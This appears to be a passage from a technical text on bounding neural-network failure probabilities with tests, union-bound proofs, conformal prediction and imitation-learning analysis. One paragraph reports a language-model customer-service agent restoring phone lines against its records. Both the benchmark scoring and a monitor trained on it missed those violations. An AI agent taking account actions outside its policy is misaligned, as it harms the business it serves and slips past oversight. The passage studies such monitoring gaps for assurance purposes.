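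The relevant distribution is that of the inputs the network receives in use. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this distribution usually has no precise mathematical definition. Verification tends to approximate it with small regions around the training examples. Testing has an advantage here because it needs only a way to draw examples from the distribution, not a formula for it.

### A probability known only from tests

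Testers estimate a network's failure probability from a sample, which may happen to contain unusually few failures. A statement such as "the failure probability is at most 0.1 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence" therefore contains two probabilities, one for the network failing and one for the test procedure giving a correct bound. Any particular bound is either right or wrong, but if testers used the procedure many times, at least 99.9 percent of the bounds it produced would be correct.

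The simplest procedure is to run n independent tests and accept the network if none fails. Let p be the true failure probability. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose we want to claim that p is at most 1 percent. The claim is wrong only if p is above 1 percent and every test passes anyway, which happens with probability below 0.99ⁿ. For 99.9 percent confidence, this must be at most 0.001:

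n ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 687.3

So 688 tests without a failure are enough. For a failure probability of 0.1 percent, the same calculation with 0.999 gives 6,905 tests. Other combinations follow in the same way:

| Failure probability to rule out | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1% | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| above 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| above 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 | 138,149 |

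Raising confidence in a given bound on the failure probability from 95 to 99.9999 percent takes less than five times as many tests, but lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. No number of tests brings the bound down to zero, so testing alone can never establish the exact contract that the original code proof needs.

If some tests fail, the exact bound is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, and *ScenicProver* uses it too. For k failures in n tests and a confidence of c, the upper bound on the failure probability is the value of p that solves

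Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − c, with the sum running from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures. The bound is therefore the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability at least 1 − c. When k is 0, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, as before.

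A single failure in 6,905 tests raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.134 percent. With ten failures, the bound is about 0.35 percent, although the observed failure rate is only 0.145 percent. A tester who wants to allow for one failure and still claim a bound of 0.1 percent needs about 9,230 tests.

At 99.9 percent confidence, 100 trials without a collision show only that the collision probability is at most 6.7 percent. Corsi and colleagues later report collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 percent for their five networks without a shield. If those rates are per trial, even the worst network would have about a 54 percent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. The physical robot they tested in 2026 had no collisions in 18 shielded runs. At the same confidence, that shows only that its collision probability is at most 32 percent, so the case for its safety has to rest on the analysis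 and the shield.

The calculation holds only if people fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will sometimes stop at a lucky moment. *ScenicProver* fixes the number for this reason. Retraining raises a similar problem. If a team trains ten networks that each fail 1 percent of the time, gives each one 688 fresh tests, and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 1 percent, ten times what the stated confidence suggests. Reusing the same tests is worse, because the team may choose a network that suits those tests in particular.

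The tests must also be independent. A recording of one drive in the crosswind car might contain 6,905 pairs of readings, but each pair shares a reading with the next, and one spell of wind may affect hundreds of them. If the network fails only in strong wind and the day was calm, all 6,905 pairs will pass. To test whole runs, the tester has to draw new wind and sensor errors for each run and count the entire run as one test.

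## How do failure probabilities combine across calls and components?

A test can bound the probability that a single answer from the network violates its guarantee, but the crosswind car's proof covers only runs in which every answer satisfies it. We can bound the probability of a violation anywhere in a run by using the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds even if the failures are related, because the sum counts any overlap more than once and so can only be too high.

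### A program logic that counts failures

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, built this rule into ordinary program proofs. Their basic statement is

⊢β c : Φ ⟹ Ψ

It means that if the code c starts in any state that satisfies the precondition Φ, the probability that the postcondition Ψ fails afterwards is at most β. Φ and Ψ are ordinary conditions on variables, such as |position| < 3, and don't involve probabilities.

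| Piece of program | What is already proved | Bound for the whole piece |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | a achieves b's precondition except with probability β₁, and b achieves Ψ except with probability β₂ | β₁ + β₂ |
| if … then a, else b | a achieves Ψ except with probability β₁, and b except with probability β₂ | the larger of β₁ and β₂ |
| one piece of code with two postconditions | the first fails with probability at most β₁, the second with at most β₂ | β₁ + β₂ for both together |
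| a loop of at most k passes | each pass preserves the invariant except with probability β | k · β |

The rule for sequences shows why the precondition matters. Let Θ be the condition between a and b. If Ψ fails at the end, either Θ failed after a, which has probability at most β₁, or Θ held and b failed to establish Ψ. The second case has probability at most β₂ because b's bound applies from every state that satisfies Θ. Applying the same argument k times gives the rule for loops.

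For the car, let Φ be the loop invariant from the code proof. Each pass of the loop draws a new wind shift and sensor error, then calls the network. Suppose that from any state satisfying Φ, the network's answer is bad with probability at most β. If the answer is good, the remaining lines always restore Φ, so they add no failure probability. One pass therefore fails with probability at most β, and 1,000 passes fail with probability at most 1,000β.

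The random draws and the call have to be treated as one unit, because an ordinary network always returns the same output for a fixed pair of readings. Its failure probability for that pair is therefore either 0 or 1.

Barthe and colleagues also show how to do such a proof without any probability theory. They add an extra variable that keeps a running total of the failure probability, and replace each random step with one that always succeeds:

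```
risk = 0
repeat 1000 times:
    ...
    change = (any number that satisfies the guarantee)
    risk   = risk + 0.0001
    ...
assert -3 <= position <= 3 and risk <= 0.1
```

An ordinary program verifier can check this. If the assertion holds, the original program violates the position limit with probability at most 0.1.

Their examples come from differential privacy, where programs add random noise to their answers so that they reveal little about any one person. In one example, a user asks Q questions and may choose each one after seeing the previous answer. The program draws noise once at the start and once per question. Each of these Q + 1 draws gets an equal share, β / (Q + 1), of the allowed failure probability β. The total failure probability is at most β even though later questions may depend on earlier answers. A controller has the same feedback, since its outputs affect the readings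 it receives next.

*Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi, 2018) automates proofs of this kind. One of its example programs flips a fair coin and then runs one of two branches, which fail with probability p and p/2. If p is 1 percent, the true failure probability is 0.75 percent. Adding the two branches' probabilities would give 1.5 percent, but only one branch runs, so the tool can report the larger of the two, 1 percent.

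Neither method can use independence between failures. For a long loop, this loosens the bound only slightly. If each of 1,000 calls fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5 percent, and the union bound gives 10 percent. Independence matters much more when the system fails only if several components fail together. If two networks each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million. Without that assumption, the best available bound is 1 in 1,000, and networks trained on similar images may well miss the same pedestrians.

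### A thousand calls

If each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in 1,000 calls is at most 10 percent. After 10,000 calls, or less than 17 minutes at ten calls per second, the bound reaches 100 percent and is useless. The exact contract kept the car on the road forever, whereas an approximate contract gives a useful guarantee only for a limited number of calls.

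The true figure may be much lower than 10 percent. If all the bad answers occur in the same few runs, only 1 run in 10,000 is affected. The figure is 10 percent if no run contains more than one bad answer. The failure probability per call is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

To guarantee at most 1 percent per run, each call may fail with probability at most 1 in 100,000. By the usual formula for tests without a failure, showing this at 99.9 percent confidence takes about 690,800 test calls. Testing whole runs instead takes almost exactly the same number of calls:

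| | Testing single calls | Testing whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to establish | 1 in 100,000 per call | 1 in 100 per run |
| Tests without a failure, at 99.9% confidence | about 690,800 | 688 |
| Calls to the network | about 690,800 | 688,000 |
| Code proof needed? | yes | no |

If a run makes 1,000 calls, dividing the allowed failure probability among them multiplies the number of tests needed by about 1,000. Each whole-run test makes 1,000 calls, so both approaches test about the same number of calls, and splitting the system saves no testing by itself. Whole-run tests also measure the system property directly, so they don't count a bad answer as a failure if it does no harm.

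Splitting can still help for other reasons. Testing a network on already labelled images may take much less work than simulating a drive. A bound per call also extends to longer runs, since going from 1,000 calls to 2,000 doubles the bound for the run, while tests of 1,000-step runs provide no evidence about step 1,001. Splitting reduces the work most when a proof can replace some of the tests.

Splitting by component can even increase the number of tests. Suppose a system has four tested components and may fail in at most 1 percent of runs. If each component is allowed a quarter of that failure rate, each needs 2,760 tests without a failure, compared with 688 for the system as a whole. One simulated run can test all four components at once, but that still takes about four times as many runs.

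### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

*ScenicProver* gives each contract a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies it, together with a confidence c. The evidence can take three forms:

- **Tests.** The tool simulates random runs and computes p from the number of failures.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof for the proof assistant Lean. If Lean accepts it, p is 1.
- **Assumptions.** The user states p and c, for example on the basis of a manufacturer's data sheet.

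When two components have bounds p₁ and p₂ with confidences c₁ and c₂, both contracts hold in the same run with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁ · c₂

The probability again comes from the union bound, written in terms of success instead of failure. If two components each work in at least 99 percent of runs, both work in at least 98 percent of runs. A proved component has p = 1, so it does not lower the bound.

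A different rule, which the developers call weak merge, combines two contracts for the same component under different conditions. Let A be a condition such as "the lead car is wide enough for the radar, and there is no rain or snow". If the component meets its guarantee with probability at least p₁ when A holds and at least p₂ when it doesn't, the overall probability is at least

p₁ · Pr(A) + p₂ · (1 − Pr(A))

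This is an average, so neither bound is subtracted from the other. When the contract for A is proved, as in the braking study, p₁ is 1 and only the other cases need tests. This saves tests only if the start of a run shows whether A holds. The tool draws random starting scenes, counts those covered by the proof as successes, and simulates only the rest.

Writing the Lean proofs for the braking study by hand took significant time. For a drone study of similar complexity, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Using AI doesn't weaken the result, because *ScenicProver* generates the statements to prove and Lean checks every proof.

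In all of these rules, a single run either satisfies a contract or doesn't. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) instead studies contracts whose assumptions are themselves about probabilities. In its example, a sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. Given that bound, a channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and given the channel's bound, a receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The whole system therefore delivers the message with probability at least 0.7, and the components' failure probabilities don't have to be added.

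Such a contract can give a tighter result, but deriving its numbers requires a model of each component's states and transition probabilities. Mertens and colleagues extend the method to models whose probabilities are not known exactly. Their rules work when the probabilities depend on shared unknown parameters, or when they may vary within a suitable range from step to step. The rules do not carry over directly when each probability can take any value in a range but must keep that value every time the system returns to the same state.

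### How much of the gain is assumed?

The drone study shows most clearly what splitting achieved. A simulated drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the ground, and move closer when it is too far away. It estimates its position by satellite navigation and by camera-based tracking. The study assumes that both estimates are accurate to within 0.3 metres in good conditions, and that the drone follows its commands closely enough in moderate wind. All of these conditions hold in 53 percent of the starting scenes, and a proof shows that the drone is safe in those scenes.

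| After 8 hours | Whole-system testing | With proofs and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Scenes counted as safe without a flight | 0 | 1,980 |
| Lower bound at 99.9% confidence | 99.61% | 99.81% |

Both methods simulated almost the same number of flights and saw no failures. The simulations in the second column show only that the drone is safe in at least 99.60 percent of the difficult scenes. The overall bound is higher because the second method treats the other 53 percent of scenes as perfectly safe. The gain therefore depends entirely on the assumed guarantees and the proofs that use them. If the drone failed in only 0.4 percent of those scenes, the gain would disappear.

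The assumptions may be reasonable, since a manufacturer may have tested a sensor far more thoroughly than 8 hours of simulation can. But that evidence comes from outside the study, and the comparison doesn't include the effort of obtaining it.

The braking study's bound of 94.59 percent, against 91.55 percent for the baseline, is harder to interpret. The calculations in the paper's appendix show that both methods split the system, although the paper describes the baseline as testing it as a whole. Both methods tested only whether the car's distance estimate was accurate to within 0.1, and assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99 percent of runs. The bounds for the distance estimate were 95.59 and 92.55 percent, and the assumption about the brakes lowered each by one percentage point. The study also used no trained network, because its camera is a simulated component that adds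 a small random error to the true distance.

The printed figures don't seem consistent. In the baseline simulations, the distance estimate was accurate in 3,374 of 3,594 usable runs, or 93.88 percent. The method with proofs gives a lower bound of 95.59 percent for the same contract and distribution of scenes. More evidence should bring a lower bound closer to the true value, but this one is well above the rate measured in the baseline.

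The proof assumes that the sensor guarantees always hold in good conditions. If they do, all 220 baseline failures must come from the other two-thirds of the scenes, for a failure rate there of about 9.3 percent. But when the researchers simulated only those scenes, the rate was 5.4 percent. Each set of simulations had more than 3,500 usable runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes violates its assumed guarantee, or the two sets differed in some other way. The paper doesn't discuss the mismatch.

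This affects how much of the improvement we should credit to the method. Skipping about a third of the scenes makes the effective sample about 1.5 times larger. At the baseline's failure rate, that would have raised the bound by about a quarter of a percentage point instead of three. The paper also reports that 15 minutes of the new method beat 8 hours of the baseline, and the saved simulations can't explain that 32-fold difference in time.

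### Does the evidence have to be independent?

*ScenicProver* assumes that all its evidence is independent. Multiplying the confidences c₁ and c₂ requires this assumption, because an unlucky sample in one test must not make an unlucky sample in the other more likely. The bound p₁ + p₂ − 1 does not require failures to be independent, so it holds even if the camera and the brakes tend to fail in the same storm.

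A single simulation can provide evidence for several contracts. This is efficient, but the tests then share samples, so they are not independent.

The independence assumption is easy to avoid. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) applies the union bound to the confidences too. If two procedures give a wrong bound with probability at most δ₁ and δ₂, both bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, however the procedures are related. For two tests at 99.9 percent confidence, this gives 99.8 percent, while multiplying gives 99.8001 percent. For 100 tests, it gives 90 percent and multiplying gives 90.5 percent, so *ScenicProver* could add the error probabilities instead of multiplying the confidences, with only a slightly lower stated confidence.

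Adding the components' failure bounds doesn't correct for flaws in the tests behind them. For example, if two components are tested in a simulator that never produces glare, both bounds may be wrong for the real system.

Such dependence is easy to miss in Huang's own data, which consist of 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up accounts and change them. The runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and in none of them did the agent break the rule against making more than one tool call per message. If only the tasks are independent, the upper bound on the violation rate is 2.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Treating all the runs as independent would lower the bound to 0.66 percent.

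Two checks can also make the same errors. The benchmark's scoring marked 231 runs as failures, and a monitor trained on those scores flagged 161 of them, compared with 93 expected by chance. This agreement doesn't confirm the scores, because the monitor learned to reproduce them. In 30 runs, the agent restored a phone line even though its records showed that the contract had ended. The scoring counted 22 of these runs as successes, and the monitor detected none of the 30.

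A sum of failure probabilities therefore covers only the failures that its terms measure. Huang's rule is to bound the probability of breaking a policy by adding the bound on failures that the scoring detects to a bound on violations that it misses. If nobody has measured the missed violations, even a perfect score proves nothing about whether the policy holds.

### Running the program on a set of answers

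One can choose an acceptable failure probability in advance instead of measuring how often a network is wrong. Each of the network's answers is then widened into a set of possible answers large enough to meet that target, and the program runs on the whole set.

Conformal prediction is a standard way to construct such sets. Suppose the network reads handwritten digits and the set may miss the true digit at most 1 percent of the time:

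1. Take 999 labelled images that were not used for training. Score each one by how little confidence the network assigns to the correct digit.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the 990th as the limit.
3. For a new image, return every digit whose score is within the limit.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 images, the set contains the true digit with probability at least 99 percent, averaged over the random choice of images. This holds for any network, but an inaccurate network produces large sets.

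*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that reads four digits and counts how many are greater than 5. The network returns a set of possible values for each digit: {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The third digit is greater than 5 whether it is a 6 or a 9, and so is the fourth. The second is greater than 5 only if it is an 8, so the program returns {2, 3} as the set of possible counts.

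Trying every combination works for four digits, but five images with four possible digits each have 1,024 combinations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) avoids trying them all by treating the sets as abstract values and using abstract interpretation, which the Racetrack analysis used to carry sets through a C program. In the example, an analyser could store {0, 8} as the range from 0 to 8. The range includes 4, which the set had ruled out, but the analyser still concludes that the count is 2 or 3.

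As usual, the over-approximation can grow with each step. When the whole program is known in advance, Ramalingam and colleagues also apply conformal prediction to intermediate results, which makes the sets smaller. In tests on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, the final sets were of reasonable size and contained the true result at the guaranteed rate.

The union bound still applies, because the final set is certain to be correct only if every input set is. With four digits and a 1 percent chance of missing each one, the result may be wrong up to 4 percent of the time. To lower this to 1 percent, each set may miss only 0.25 percent of the time, which requires larger sets. For 1,000 calls and a 1 percent bound per run, the limit is again 1 in 100,000 per call. Conformal prediction then needs at least 99,999 labelled examples, because with fewer it has to return every possible answer.

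Bastani (2021), in *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, divides the allowed error in the same way but adjusts a threshold instead of returning a set. If a program counts the people in up to N images and may undercount with probability at most ε, each call may miss a person with probability at most ε/N. This limit is 0.25 percent when N is 20 and ε is 5 percent. Bastani's algorithm uses labelled images to choose how confident the network must be before the program counts a person. To stay within the limit, the program may have to count many doubtful cases and therefore overcount.

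Bastani also divides δ, the allowed probability that the whole procedure fails, by N. This seems more cautious than necessary if every call uses the same threshold and the images come from the same distribution, because a threshold that is good enough for one call is then good enough for all of them. But dividing δ = 0.001 by 1,000 only about doubles the number of failure-free tests required.

The wording of the guarantee can matter more than either number. "If the image shows a person, the network detects it" holds for every image without a person. If only 1 image in 100 shows a person, a network that never detects anyone satisfies the guarantee on 99 percent of images. Bastani therefore also allows a conditional guarantee over only the images that show a person. The contracts in *ScenicProver* have the same weakness, since a run that violates the assumption counts as satisfying the contract.

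Widened answers are harder to use when a program has to make a decision. *Quasar* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language in which language models write programs that call other models. One such program finds the drinks in a photograph and asks a second model whether each one contains alcohol. If the answer is widened to {yes, no}, Quasar runs both branches of the `if` statement and keeps both results, whereas an ordinary Python program can run only one branch.

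This works as long as the branches only calculate something. A bank's program can calculate both outcomes of a loan application, but it can't both grant the loan and refuse it. The bank must decide in advance what to do if the final result is {grant, refuse}, such as passing the application to a member of staff. Even if the probability that the set is wrong is small, the program is useful only if the set usually contains a single answer.

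## What if the program itself decides which inputs the network receives?

Tests can bound how often a network breaks its contract on inputs from a particular source, such as a simulator that places a car at random positions. But when the program runs, its own branches, loops and earlier actions determine what the network receives. A controller that drifts towards the left edge of the road sends the network mostly readings from that edge. If the network's errors are concentrated on those readings, it will fail far more often than it did in the tests.

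Tests bound the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from the test distribution. Adding up failure probabilities over a run requires a bound for the distribution of inputs that the program passes to the network, which may differ from the test distribution.

The program logic of Barthe and colleagues works for any U because its bound β has to hold from every state that satisfies the precondition. An average error rate doesn't provide such a β. In the earlier example, the crosswind car's network failed on only about 0.15 percent of uniformly drawn inputs, all with a previous reading of at most −3 and a current one of at least 3. But the loop invariant allows a state in which the previous reading is −3 and the car will be at almost +2 if the wind doesn't shift. With uniform wind shifts and sensor errors, the next reading from that state has about a 3.1 percent chance of being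 at least 3. The network can't fail from most other states, but β has to cover this worst case, so the logic's bound reaches 100 percent after 32 passes.

### Acting on one kind of answer

Suppose a port uses a neural network to identify the contents of containers from scans. Out of 10,000 scans, the network gets 100 (1 percent) wrong and labels 200 (2 percent) "empty". The program releases those 200 containers without inspection. All 100 errors may be among them, in which case half of the released containers are not empty.

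If a network is wrong on a share ε of inputs and gives a particular answer on a share q, up to ε/q of those answers may be wrong. The overall error rate can't rule this out, so testers have to measure the error rate among the "empty" answers separately.

*Uncertain〈T〉* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) reports a similar effect in an edge detector. The network approximated a formula for how sharply brightness changes at a pixel, with an average error of 3.4 percent. The program reported an edge whenever the network's output was above 0.1. It found every real edge, but 36 percent of the edges it reported were false. The 3.4 percent measures how large the errors are, not how often they occur, and even a small error can change the decision when the correct value is near the threshold.

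To reduce the false reports, Bornholt and colleagues trained many networks on the same data and used the spread of their outputs to estimate how likely an edge was. When the program reported an edge only if its probability was above 80 percent, 99 percent of the reported edges were real, but the program missed 29 percent of the real edges.

### Asking again

A program that can detect a bad answer may repeat the call when it finds one, but a deterministic network returns the same answer for the same scan. If the network fails on 1 percent of scans, three attempts also all fail on 1 percent of scans. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a million. The second call receives only scans on which the first one failed, so its error rate is 100 percent.

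Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeated answers can differ. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how much combining repeated answers helps on tasks such as checking whether evidence supports a claim. The median correlation between the errors of repeated runs was 1.00. Taking the majority of three runs reduced the average loss, a measure of the harm from wrong decisions, by only 0.001.

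Changing the input before each retry can make a wrong approval more likely. Suppose a planner proposes one route after another until a network approves one, and the network wrongly approves 1 percent of dangerous routes. If every available route is dangerous, the loop stops only when the network makes a mistake. If the errors are independent, the network has a 63 percent chance of approving at least one of the first 100 routes.

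### Taking a vote

Like the two pedestrian detectors, three networks that vote may make errors on the same inputs. If each is wrong on 1 percent of scans, all three can be wrong on the same 1 percent, compared with one scan in a million if their errors were independent.

The vote can even be less accurate than a single network. Suppose A and B both fail on 0.5 percent of scans, A and C on a different 0.5 percent, and B and C on a third 0.5 percent. Each network is wrong on 1 percent of scans, but the majority vote is wrong on 1.5 percent.

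Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

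Trained models often share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. The weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

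*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much such a vote is worth. If the errors of any two voters have correlation γ, the votes of n voters vary as much as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, 15 voters are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than 2.

Using models from different families may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs of models agreed on a false verdict 8.4 percent of the time within a family and 8.9 percent across families. With another type, the figures were 9.8 and 8.9 percent.

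### How much worse can it get?

One inequality limits the damage. Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in use as in testing, so that U(x) ≤ B · D(x) for every input x. Let F be the set of inputs on which the network breaks its contract. Then, summing over the inputs in F,

Pr_U(F) = Σ U(x) ≤ Σ B · D(x) = B · Pr_D(F)

The failure probability therefore grows by a factor of at most B. For continuous inputs, the same argument works with densities and integrals. We can't improve the bound without knowing where the failures are, because F may consist of exactly the inputs that have become B times as likely.

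Suppose the port's program calls a second network only when the first one outputs "empty", which happens for 2 percent of all scans. Each of these scans is 50 times as likely at this call as in the full set, so B = 50, and an error rate of 1 percent in general testing can become 50 percent at the call. For the program that retries after a failure, B is 100 and the bound is 100 percent, which is also the actual error rate. Corsi and colleagues applied the same inequality to their robot when they multiplied the unsafe share of its input region by the highest density of its visits.

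Under this bound, testers who use scans in general must show an error rate of at most 0.02 percent to guarantee a rate of at most 1 percent at the second network's call. At 99.9 percent confidence, this takes about 34,500 labelled scans without a failure. If they test only on scans that the first network classifies as "empty", they need 688, also without a failure. They still have to run the first network on about 34,400 scans to find those 688, but they don't have to label the rest.

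The bound is useless against an adversary. A smuggler who knows one scan x that fools the network can produce it every time, so U(x) = 1. Because the network fails on x, D(x) can be at most ε, the tested failure probability. B must then be at least 1/ε, which makes the bound B · ε at least 100 percent. If the inputs are continuous, a single input usually has probability 0 under D, so no finite B exists. Lowering ε doesn't help as long as the smuggler can still find one bad scan. A proved contract guarantees that no such scan exists.

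A new environment can cause the same problem without an adversary. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider a controller that learns from an expert's recorded actions. If the situations the controller faces in use never occur in the recordings, even unlimited recordings can't determine what the expert would do in them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In a control loop, one bad answer from the network can lead to inputs that the tests never covered. Researchers have studied this most in imitation learning, which trains a network to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the number of steps.

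Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert encounters, the network chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. Then

expected cost of the network ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

The square comes from multiplying two factors of T. Until its first mistake, the network does what the expert would do, so the error rate measured on the expert's runs still applies. By the union bound, at most a fraction Tε of runs contain a mistake. After a mistake, the network may be in unfamiliar situations and get every remaining step wrong, so such a run contains at most T mistakes.

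*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a learner that never recovers from its first mistake. If ε is 0.1 percent, this learner averages 4.9 wrong steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200. If each mistake affected only one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. The theorem assumes that the environment stays the same and that ε comes from the expert's own runs. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) constructs an example in which the data come from other situations, and reducing the error on that data doesn't bring the network's performance any closer to the expert's.

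For a safety proof, one mistake may be enough to violate the system property, so what matters is the share of runs with any mistake. This is at most Tε, which grows only linearly in T. However, this bound counts any departure from the expert as a mistake, while a contract usually allows a range of answers. The crosswind car's network may stay within 1.25 of the formula previous − 2 · reading but always err to the same side. The car then spends most of its time on one side of the road, where tests based on the formula's runs contain few readings. The network still satisfies its contract, but the failure probability estimated from those tests no longer applies.

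When actions are continuous, it is impractical to count a network's mistakes, because its steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore uses the ratio of the network's errors in use to its errors on the expert's data. It describes systems in which this ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the systems are stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies out quickly. This holds for any smooth, deterministic network that learns only from recordings of the expert. In a simulation of one such system, applying no control at all eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned controllers.

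Such growth can be avoided. Simchowitz and colleagues show that simple imitation works if the expert's recordings are varied enough, and that choosing several actions at a time can also help. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with a suitable training objective and one network for all steps, the error bound for copying a deterministic expert grows linearly with the number of steps. But this result concerns how many recordings the training needs. If a tester knows only ε, the error can still grow quadratically.

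### Testing the assembled system

Testers can remove the mismatch by running the complete program, recording the inputs it passes to the network, and checking the contract on those inputs. D and U are then the same, and B is 1.

Ross and colleagues built a training method called DAgger on this idea. They let the network act, asked the expert for the correct action in each situation it reached, added the answers to the training data and retrained. Suppose ε is measured on the situations the network itself reaches, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. The total extra penalty is then at most uTε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and this bound grows linearly with T. If recovery is impossible, u may be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T². *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the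 method to agents built on language models, which also reach situations that their teacher's runs don't cover.

However, the measured probability applies to only one combination of components. A new sensor or controller changes which inputs reach the network. So does retraining, because the network's earlier answers affect its later inputs. In the exact split proof, retraining affected only the network proof, but here every such change may require new runs of the whole system.

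The B-fold bound can extend old test results to the new system, but in a loop the factors multiply. If a change makes each step's outcomes at most 10 percent more likely, a situation after 50 steps may be up to 1.1⁵⁰ (about 117) times as likely as before. Since testing whole runs already measures the system property, checking the contract during those runs is mainly useful for finding which component caused a failure.

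### A separate bound for each state

If the network fails with probability at most β in every state, this bound holds whichever states the program visits, and the logic of Barthe and colleagues applies. The probability then comes from conditions that can vary while the state stays the same, such as light or sensor noise. Perception contracts already separate the true state from these conditions.

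Testers can't test every state, so they divide the states into cells and test each cell. Suppose there are 1,000 cells, and we want to bound the failure rate in each at 1 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence that all the bounds are correct. By the union bound, each cell needs 99.9999 percent confidence, which requires 1,375 tests without a failure. The total is 1.375 million tests, and a bound of 1 percent per call is still too weak for long runs.

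The same problem can also occur within a single cell, because the program may always enter the cell at the same corner, where the cell's average may not hold. Conditions that persist, such as glare, cause another problem. If glare makes the network steer left, glare will be more common when the car is far to the left than it was in tests that chose position and lighting independently. The bound for that position no longer applies.

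### Checking the bounds in a new environment

Peper and colleagues combine bounds for each state with a check on data from the place where the system will be used. They divide the true states into tiles, collect the network's estimates in each tile, and use the Clopper–Pearson method to compute a range for the probability of each possible estimate. Separately, they use the known controller and equations of motion to find which tiles the system may enter next. The tool PRISM then computes the lowest probability of success that the ranges allow. If the controller changes, they must repeat this computation, but the ranges remain valid because the ranges depend only on the true state.

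For the new environment, they collect fresh pairs of true states and estimates. In each tile, they start with a uniform belief about the probabilities of the estimates and update it with the new counts. The tile's score is the probability, under the updated belief, that those probabilities lie within the old ranges. The system's score, 1 − γ, is the median over all tiles. This is meant to show that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β, PRISM's lower bound.

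In the first experiment, a simulated agent has to come within 2 units of a target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but gets only a noisy estimate of the target's. The researchers collected 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles and obtained lower bounds of 69 to 84 percent on the probability of success, depending on the starting point. They then created changed environments by adding a constant error to the estimates, and did 1,000 runs in each.

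| | Unchanged (4 tests) | Changed (10 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error added | 0 | 2.45 to 3.00 |
| Observed success rate | 100% | 50.5% down to 2.5% |
| Median score | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.00 |

The score separates the two groups perfectly, but the changes are drastic. Even in the mildest changed environment, the agent failed about half the time. The researchers left out errors between 0 and 2.45 because they could not tell whether the old model still covered them. These smaller changes would be the hardest to notice without such a check.

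The median also doesn't provide the confidence that Peper and colleagues' theorem requires. PRISM's bound is valid only if the ranges are right in every tile the system may visit, but a median of 0.78 means only that half of the tiles score at least 0.78. For the union bound to give 99 percent confidence in all 576 tiles, the average tile could have at most a 0.0017 percent chance of being wrong. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise lower the score, and it works well as an alarm.

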